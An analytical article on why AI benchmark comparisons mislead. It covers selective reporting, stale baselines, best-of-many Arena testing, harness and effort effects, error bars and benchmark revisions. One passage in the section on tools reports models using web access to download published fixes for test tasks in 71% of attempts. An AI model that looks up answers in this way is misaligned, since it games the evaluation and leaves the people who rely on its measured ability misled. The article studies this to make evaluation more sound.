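| Test | Best leading model | Inkling | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | not reported | not reported | 98.6 |
| MMLU | not reported | not reported | 90.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | not reported | 81.7 |
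| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 77.1 | 49.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |

Sarvam-105B's scores look excellent on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and MMLU (general knowledge), but there are no rival scores to compare them with. Other developers had stopped reporting these tests, most likely because of saturation. On harder tests that all three groups report, Sarvam-105B is far behind. Someone who saw only its best results could think it close to the frontier, even if each of those results is accurate.

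Other missing scores are less informative. No Indian model had a published score on any of the cybersecurity tests in the study, and Agarwal and Jain rightly decline to treat this as evidence of weakness. The leading developers also leave gaps. Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, but Agarwal and Jain found no figures from Anthropic for three of the other coding tests. Those gaps are not evidence about its ability to write code. In its later table, OpenAI listed Opus 5 at 73.7% on one of the three, DeepSWE, within half a point of the lead.

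The study's own comparison was also out of date within about a month of its data collection, because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had overtaken its leading group on many tests. The gap it found on Humanity's Last Exam is so large that this hardly changes the conclusion, but a conclusion based on a smaller gap might no longer hold.

### How recent must a baseline be?

Research papers have the same problem, with longer delays, because other teams keep releasing work during the months between submission and publication. Machine-learning conferences therefore allow a grace period for "contemporaneous" work, which is so recent that a paper need not have outperformed it.

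For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a paper because it compared badly with work that appeared online after 1 March, about eleven weeks before the paper deadline. Authors still had to cite and discuss such work, and to run comparisons where feasible. The 2024 guide for ICLR, another large conference, used a four-month period, counted from publication at a peer-reviewed venue, and excused authors for not knowing about papers available only as preprints. That exemption would be very broad if applied to commercial models, because developers usually announce results in blog posts and system cards that are never peer reviewed.

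There is a good case for some grace period. Running a new baseline takes money and time, which a university group may not have a week before a deadline. Without a cut-off, a reviewer could reject almost any paper by pointing to a model released the day before. An idea can also be new and useful even if another team has just scored higher with a different method.

The case for updating is that readers want to know which model is best now, and a few months is a long time in this field. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of Gemini Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. All four would fit into ICLR's four-month grace period, so a paper could meet the rule with a baseline three versions behind.

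These two aims conflict less than they seem to. A grace period is a rule about whether to accept a paper, and it is reasonable to accept one that tests an idea against recently superseded models. The rule doesn't justify a claim that the paper's system beats the best available. A paper that makes that claim should either include results for the newest rival or state the date up to which the claim holds. NeurIPS comes close to this by still asking for comparisons where feasible.

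Old baselines are harder to excuse in launch announcements, because large companies write them to make a claim about the present. OpenAI included Fable 5.1 within weeks. Google's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash dates its results to August 2026 and includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was then about three weeks old. But even developers with current data may leave out one of their own models when the comparison is awkward. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, it published an overview of the Gemini 4 series that omitted Argon, as the programmer Willison noticed.

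### Weak baselines in earlier research

The problem is older than today's language models. *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, a 2009 paper by Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, examined research on search engines. Conditions for comparison were unusually good in that field because many groups tested their systems on the same document collections from TREC, a series of public evaluations. Armstrong and colleagues gathered the scores reported on these collections in papers at two major conferences between 1998 and 2008.

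Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but there was little sign of progress over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC evaluations, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best of those systems. Because a weak baseline is easy to beat, each paper could be correct about its own experiment without the improvements adding up to overall progress.

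Musgrave, Belongie and Lim went further in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) and reran old and new methods. Metric learning trains a network to place similar items, such as photographs of the same bird species, close together. Papers had claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Some had combined the new method with a stronger network than the baseline used, or had used the test results to choose when to stop training.

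Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and chose its settings by the same procedure, without using the test data. Most of the newer methods' advantage disappeared, and two of the oldest methods, contrastive and triplet loss, performed about as well as the newest ones.

Fable 5.1 roughly doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench-Science in both its developer's table and a competitor's. This is much better evidence than a gain over a baseline that only one team has run, so it would be wrong to conclude that recent gains in language models are as hollow as those in the older studies. Those studies are more relevant to small gains, where running the rival model a little more carefully could close the gap.

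### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing several versions of its model and publishing only the best score. This works even if all the versions are equally good.

Suppose there are two equal variants with measured scores *a* and *b*. The higher score is

max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2

The higher of two identical variants' scores equals their mean plus half the gap between them. Chance errors cancel out in the mean on average, leaving the variants' true score. The half-gap is positive whenever the scores differ, so the higher score overstates the variants' ability on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the expected excess is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. It grows with the number of variants, to about 1.5σ for ten and 2σ for 27. With a standard error of 10 rating points, a developer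 that tests 27 identical variants can expect the highest-scoring one to score about 20 points too high.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. A few large developers could test many variants this way and publish only the results they chose. To check the role of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received different ratings, with other models ranked between them.

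Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received far more of the site's data than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they trained a small model on different amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% with the largest share. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but much of their evidence came from the site's own records of votes.

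LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. It argued that any developer could test models before release, and that doing so helped developers learn what users prefer. It objected that the researchers had measured the training benefit on a separate automated test instead of the live site. It also criticised their simulation of best-of-many testing for treating variants as equal when some may really be better. This last point is valid, because choosing a better variant is ordinary product development, and only the part of its lead that comes from chance is misleading.

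LMArena also pointed out that models keep collecting votes after release, which reduces the error. If a variant wins after 3,000 votes with a rating 20 points too high, and then receives 27,000 more votes, the combined rating will be only about 2 points too high. But by then the developer has probably already published the first rating in its announcement.

Meta advertised a second-place LMArena rating for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation, but it released a different version, which later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and in April 2025 it updated its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluations. After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena was open to changing how often it showed each model to users. It refused to publish the scores of unreleased variants, saying that nobody outside could test them.

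Launch tables can have the same problem. OpenAI notes that the scores in its table for GPT-6 Astra are the maximum at any effort setting. If a model does about equally well at its top few settings, taking the highest score inflates its result slightly by chance. The effect is smaller than for the Arena variants because all the settings face the same tasks and their errors partly coincide. The comparison is also uneven whenever a rival's score comes from a single setting, as with Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, where the published result used high effort.

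## How much of a score gap comes from the test setup or from chance?

Leading models are often only a few points apart on a benchmark. Running the test differently can move a score by that much, and so can chance when the setup stays fixed. The effort setting usually has the largest effect, sometimes more than 20 points. Changing the harness usually moves a strong model's score by a few points, although some models score more than ten points higher in one harness than in another.

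### Prompt, sampling and tools

On multiple-choice tests, the wording of the prompt now matters little. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

Some discrepancies are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not identify how, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. A few older models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing because they did not write their answers in the required format.

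Randomness matters more on long tasks, where a small difference early on can lead a model to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each set of ten identical runs, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was mostly 1 to 2 points.

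Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely word every time, but scores still varied because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic. Using a temperature of zero can also change the score. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Tools can inflate scores by letting models look up the answer. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), models had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Legitimate tools can also change a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that adding one search assistant reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

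### The harness

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. The newer *Harness-Bench* tested ten models in seven harnesses. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness scores were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, the small Qwen3.8-27B, varied by 39.2 points because it scored very low in two harnesses. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less.

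Chance accounts for part of these gaps. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once per task, and the highest of seven scores would exceed the lowest even if all seven harnesses were equally good. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of each change of harness with the effect of rerunning the same setup. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

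On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

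Two models were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because some of its responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, where it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. So a harness effect measured on one model does not reliably predict the effect on another.

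The harness can affect how much text a model processes much more than it affects the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that the same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the text it processed per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

### One harness for all, or the best for each model?

Supporters of a standard harness argue that it isolates the model's contribution, because if two models have the same tools, prompts and limits, better software around one of them cannot explain its lead. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models. Artificial Analysis uses standard harnesses too, running Terminal-Bench with mini-SWE-agent and several other tests with its own harness, Stirrup.

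Testing models in the same harness may be unfair, because a harness may suit one model and hamper another. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra led Kimi K3 by 8.5 points in Claude Code, but Kimi K3 led by 2.4 points in OpenCode. Developers can also train a model to work in a particular harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

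In *Harness-Bench*, choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one harness for all, raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. The average score, which includes partial credit, hardly changed. For a typical model, the choice of harness therefore matters less than the most striking examples suggest.

The right method depends on the question. A standard harness suits a company replacing the model in an existing product, or a researcher testing whether a new model or better software caused a gain. A buyer choosing between finished coding agents needs to see each model in its best harness, and so does a government body assessing how dangerous a model could be in capable hands.

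A result from one harness may not hold in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.577.

In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking rules, the same Qwen model ranked first of four with 93.6% in a harness with a reviewer, but last with 82.1% in a harness where it had to search for the bank's policy. The uncertainty ranges of models with adjacent ranks overlapped, so the exact order in each harness is doubtful.

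*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. This costs more, but it is the most convincing way to show that a lead comes from the model itself.

### Effort settings and limits

Claude Opus 5.5's score on the October Intelligence Index differed by 23 points between low and maximum effort. Artificial Analysis reported comparable gaps for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (29 points) and GPT-6.1 Sol (20 points). GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was only 10 points on the previous version of the index, so the effect of effort also depends on the tasks.

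Comparing models at the same named setting doesn't solve the problem, because "high" may mean different amounts of computation at different companies. Comparing them at similar cost is better, and it can reverse a ranking. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55, but it cost $10.04 per task against $1.27. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task and scored 35. Someone who could spend only $1.27 per task would therefore find GPT-6.1 Sol about 20 points better.

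Limits on time, memory and the number of steps can also favour one model. OpenAI's 300-turn limit roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent software flaws. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

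Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the model could solve tasks in ways that had previously run out of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages, which fails under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and succeed. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, a fivefold increase added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match.

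Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits and allows eight hours for every task. Leading models rarely ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

### Graders and provider faults

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions a simple grading error, in which scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, some of them in the grading. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents stayed almost the same. Such defects can make it misleading to compare a corrected score with an uncorrected one, while doing little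 harm to comparisons within one version.

When a language model does the grading, the choice of grader also affects the score. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run GDP.pdf, a document-reading test made by Surge AI, but they use different graders and give models the documents in different forms. Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable. On its office-work test, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies as judges to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family.

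Faults at the company that hosts a model can lower its score. Epoch AI found hosts that rejected requests at busy times, returned incomplete answers or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss through one host lost the effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. The software interface can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and a standard one.

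Hosts made more errors with a newer model than with established ones, so comparisons made soon after a model's release are the most vulnerable to these errors. Artificial Analysis tries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results distorted by persistent failures.

### Standard errors and paired differences

Even a perfect setup leaves chance error. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is

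SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the gap between models A and B, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using their results on each task:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 Cov(A, B))

The last term is the covariance of the two scores. It equals *r* × SE(A) × SE(B), where *r* is the correlation between the models' results on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so the correlation is usually positive. An unusually easy set of tasks then raises both scores, and much of the increase cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. This makes the gap less uncertain only if both models are tested on the same tasks, and calculating the reduction requires each model's result on each task, which launch tables don't include.

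Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about as large as that of a single score. For two models with similar scores, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Readers can therefore roughly estimate the gap's standard error without the results on each task.

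The rule also helps in reading charts. Epoch AI draws error bars one standard error either side of a score, which cover the true value about 68% of the time. If two such bars of equal length just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large about 5% of the time if their results had a correlation of 0.5, and about 16% of the time if their results were independent.

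Running the same tasks again averages out the chance variation in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from which tasks were selected. In an example by Miller with task difficulties spread evenly, three attempts per task instead of one would reduce a score's standard error by about a quarter, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by about 42%.

Repetition helps more when models are compared on the same tasks. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that a gap must normally reach 11 points to be statistically significant (expected by chance no more than 5% of the time). Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

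These formulas treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. Readers who care only about the exact tasks on the test could ignore the error from selecting them, but most want to know how a model will do on similar work elsewhere. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's makers for error bars that reflect only the variation between runs. But benchmark makers select tasks by hand, so the formulas can't account for a selection that favours one kind of model.

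Miller also calculates how many questions a benchmark needs to detect a 3-point gap four times out of five. The published answer of 969 is too high because it uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference on each question. Under Miller's own assumptions, the variance is 1/12, which gives about 727 questions. Most tests of long tasks still contain far fewer, and the calculation leaves out the randomness in each answer.

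Later work shows that the usual error bars can be too narrow on small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals for 100-question tests contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula fails when a model solves nothing, because it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For the four models that solved none of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra's 3% lies inside that range, although solving even one open problem is remarkable.

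Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. AA-Briefcase may have the same weakness, since its 91 tasks come from only four business scenarios. If a model tends to do well or badly on a scenario as a whole, the effective number of tasks is much smaller than 91.

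### A worked example: FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a model can change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change. It has 132 tasks. In October, Artificial Analysis reported 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for each of the next three models, including GPT-6 Astra. The standard errors for the two scores are

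√(0.46 × 0.54/132) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

√(0.42 × 0.58/132) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The standard error of the 4-point gap depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate:

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 points | −8 to +16 points |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | −4.5 to +12.5 points |
| 0.75 | 3.1 points | −2 to +10 points |

All three intervals include zero, so the lead alone is not enough to show which model is better, though it is some evidence for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader with no prior reason to prefer either model could put the odds in its favour at about three to one if the two models' results are independent, or nearly five to one if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, a 4-point gap would need about 590 tasks to be statistically significant.

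The standard errors are upper bounds for two reasons. The formula assumes each attempt scores 0 or 1, but FrontierCode gives partial scores to attempts that pass all the essential checks, and partial scores vary less. Artificial Analysis also averages three attempts per task, which reduces the variation further.

Repeated attempts alone would probably not establish which model ranks higher. Suppose each attempt scores 0 or 1, difficulties are spread evenly as in Miller's example, and the two models' chances of success on each task correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the gap would be about 3.8 points with three attempts and 2.5 with unlimited attempts. Even with unlimited attempts, a lead would have to be about 4.9 points to be statistically significant. The actual threshold could be lower, and anyone with the scores for each task could calculate it.

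### Why many comparisons produce false leads

The 5% threshold applies to one comparison chosen in advance. If two equally good models take nine independent tests, the chance that at least one test shows a significant gap is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, or 405 comparisons over nine tests, and about 20 of those would look significant by chance. Anyone who searches a large results table for the most impressive lead is likely to find one of these chance gaps.

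Liu and Han and *The Harness Is the Model* both correct for this with Holm's method. The method starts with the smallest p-value, which is the probability that equal models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 45 comparisons, that value must be below 0.05/45 to count as significant. The next smallest must be below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. On a test like FrontierCode, where each gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, the largest lead would have to be about 14 points to pass the first step. The method prevents most false leads, but with a threshold this high it also misses many real ones.

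Small leads can be convincing together even if none is significant alone. If two models were equal, the chance that the same one would lead on all nine independent tests would be about 0.4%. This reasoning works for a fixed set of tests, but not for a launch table whose rows the developer chose after seeing the scores.

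## What happens to rankings and gaps when a benchmark is revised?

A revision usually changes every model's score, but rarely by the same amount, so the gaps between models grow or shrink. Two models can even swap places when neither has changed. The Intelligence Index is a good example because Artificial Analysis revised it heavily three times between 4 September and 27 October 2026, and several models have scores on more than one version.

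### Three revisions in eight weeks

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the changes. Percentages beside the tests are their weights in the index.

| | v4.2 (4 September) | v4.3 (7 September) | v5 (27 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (10%) | AutomationBench-AA (5%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) |
| Removed | GPQA Diamond | τ³-Banking | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR |
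| New edition | AA-LCR | Terminal-Bench | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-Omniscience |
| Weight on held-out tests | 40% | 45% | 60% |

Version 4.2 also moved weight from coding and science to general tests. Version 4.3 kept those weights, and version 5 gave knowledge work, coding, science and general tests a quarter of the weight each.

Artificial Analysis had been preparing version 5 for months but held changes back to keep the index stable through several major launches. It changed course on 4 September and released parts of version 5 early, because the best models were improving so quickly that it feared the index would become less useful. The early changes were meant to bring the tests closer to real work and make them harder to game.

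Delaying a revision lets readers compare a new model with last month's, but on tests that leave the best models little room to pull ahead. Revising quickly gives those models more room, but their scores can no longer be compared with last month's. The changes have continued since October. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt, and its *CritPt Benchmark* already refers to version 5.0.2 of the index.

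### The same models on different versions

GPT-6 Astra's standing changed twice within a week of its launch. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis described its performance on the index as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day later, on version 4.2, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol. By 9 September, on version 4.3, it was 6 points ahead of Sol and tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

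The switch to Terminal-Bench 4.0 helps to explain the last step. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%. Because the benchmark makes up 10% of the index, that lead contributes 1.9 index points. The best score on the previous edition was already 91%, which left less room for such a lead. Since Artificial Analysis had planned the changes for months, there is no sign that it chose them to favour OpenAI. But choosing the date of a revision still influences which launch looks like a breakthrough.

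Five models have scores on both version 4.1.1, in use from 6 August, and version 4.3. The August scores for Claude Opus 5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna from Willison.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
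| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

The three strongest models kept their order, but DeepSeek V4 Pro went from one point ahead of Luna to two points behind. Leads that small mean little on any version. The change in larger gaps is more informative. Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from 10 points in August to 15 in September.

Minor updates can shift scores too. Version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the models that grade the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists July scores of 59 for Sol and 51 for Luna. Under the new version, Sol gained 2 points, to 61, and Luna gained 1, to 52.

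### Did open-weight models really fall behind?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the models. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, it reported a gap of 12 points between the leading model and the best open-weight model, up from 3 points on version 4.3. Because the two gaps were measured on different versions, the increase alone doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind.

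The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. Artificial Analysis did not name the two models behind the 3-point gap. They were probably not the ones that led when version 4.3 came out. The top score was then 53, and the version 4.3 announcement listed no open-weight model at 47 or above, which suggests a gap of at least 6 points. Newer models, most likely including Kimi K3.1 Pro, must have narrowed it by October. Artificial Analysis also quotes version 4.3 results for other autumn models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it may well have compared the same pair on both versions, but readers cannot confirm this from the announcement.

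Comparing two models that were certainly tested on both versions gives a cleaner check. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32, so the gap between them grew from at most 11 points to 25. The new version therefore widened this gap without any new model. Closed models could lose ground too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Astra in September but was 7 points behind it on version 5.

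Four tests account for almost all of the 12-point gap. The Kimi score on FrontierCode comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.08 |
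| CritPt v2 | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |

These add up to about 11.5 points. The other five tests carry half the weight, and the score differences on them roughly cancel out, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. All four tests in the table were new or revised in version 5. If the 3-point figure compares the same two models, the change of tests explains the whole increase.

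杨 connects the wider gap with private questions and a greater weight on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Private questions can explain only a small part. Their share rose by 15 percentage points, all from FrontierCode 2.0, which contributes about 3 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, both public, contribute nearly 7. HLE-Diamond consists of cleaned-up questions from a test that has been public since early 2025, so fresh questions can hardly explain a 31-point gap.

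Changing the weights of the tests that stayed had even less effect. Only GDP.pdf changed weight, from 10% to 5%, and no model scores above 33% on it, so this can have moved the gap by at most 1.7 points. Harder tasks and a different mix of skills are the most likely explanation, though these scores are not enough to separate their effects.

The definition of "open-weight" affects the gap more than any of this. When Artificial Analysis published version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released the model's weights but planned to do so by 4 November. Among models that people could already download, the best scored 32, which made the gap 26 points.

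### CritPt without its easiest questions

CritPt, the set of 70 physics problems, shows how a revision can widen the gap between models' scores even when the models' answers stay the same. Its makers revised the problems for version 2, and Artificial Analysis now lets models run code while solving them. The index counts only 40 of the 70, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in each of five attempts when version 2 came out.

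GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 remaining problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solve all 30 of the others, their scores on the full set are

GPT-6 Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40)/70 = 84%

Claude Opus 5.5: (30 + 0.61 × 40)/70 ≈ 78%

Astra's 11-point lead on the CritPt subset shrinks to about 6 points on the full set. CritPt has a 10% weight in the index, so the lead contributes 1.1 index points on the subset and 0.6 on the full set. That half-point difference matters because Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only one point overall.

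Removing problems that both models always solve widens the gap between them, but increases its standard error by almost the same proportion, so the wider gap is no stronger as evidence. Removing these problems therefore does little harm to a comparison between leading models, as long as readers don't treat the 11-point gap after removal as a bigger lead than the 6-point gap before it.

Dropping the easier problems does more harm when comparing weaker models. Suppose two such models each solve 4 of the 40 hard problems, but one solves 25 of the 30 easier problems and the other solves 15. Both score 10% on the hard subset, although they would score 41% and 27% on the full set.

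Ranking the seven models on the problems they helped select is also biased against them, because every dropped problem was one that all seven had solved. Suppose two models would each score 84% on the full set. One is among the seven, so it solves all 30 dropped problems, and it solves 72% of the rest. The other is a newcomer that solves only 27 of the 30. To reach the same total, the newcomer must solve more of the harder problems that remain, so it scores 79.5% on the subset and appears 7.5 points better than an equally good model.

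The effect disappears if the newcomer also solves all 30, as a much stronger model probably would. Among models of similar strength, though, the subset favours those released after the selection, so it may slightly exaggerate progress. Chance can add to this, because an easy problem stays in the subset if one of the seven fails it through bad luck. If Artificial Analysis then reports the same attempts it used for the selection, that failure counts against the model. New attempts would avoid this. The firm still runs all 70 problems, so the full score is a useful check.

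Scores on the original CritPt are much lower. Sous (2026) reported in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%. CritPt has a weight of 10% in the index, so going from 32% to 72% adds 4 points, as much as Astra's whole rise between versions 4.3 and 5 of the index. Even Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, reaches only 35.7% on the original, according to Artificial Analysis. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 72%, which comes from the revised test.

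### Corrections that affect some models more than others

Fixing a marking error sounds neutral, but it helps most the models that the error had hurt most. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, most of them at Yale, audit six physics benchmarks. On one of them, PHYBench, the order of three leading models changed:

| Model | Original score | Corrected score |
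|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

PHYBench's grading software compares a model's formula with the one in the answer key, and it often failed to recognise a correct formula written another way. For the tension in a rope, Sol answered *P*/(3√6) and got no credit, although this equals the key's √6*P*/18. Gemini's original 20-point lead over Sol came largely from grading errors. After correction, the three models are too close to rank, since a score near 90% on the remaining 87 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

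The audit's design slightly favours Sol. On this benchmark, the physicists examined only questions on which all of Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, and they removed the flawed ones. They removed just 13 of 100 questions. Even if Sol had failed all 13, removing them would have raised its score only to about 30%, and the rest of the increase came from better marking.

AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers, had a gentler revision. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was 0.6. Half the models therefore lost at most 0.6 points each, so the other half lost at least 3.4 on average.

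Two models from opposite halves could therefore easily have moved 3 points relative to each other, although Artificial Analysis described the scores as mostly aligned. But on its methodology page, it advises against comparing the versions directly. The averages don't show why some models lost more. One possible reason is familiarity with the published questions. A model that scored 20 points higher on those 600 than on the rest would have lost 2 points from their removal alone.

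### Tests refreshed on a schedule

Some benchmarks are designed from the start to change. According to LLM Stats, LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. Evaluators can then limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorised. *LiveBench* similarly draws on recent information sources, and SWE-rebench uses recent software issues.

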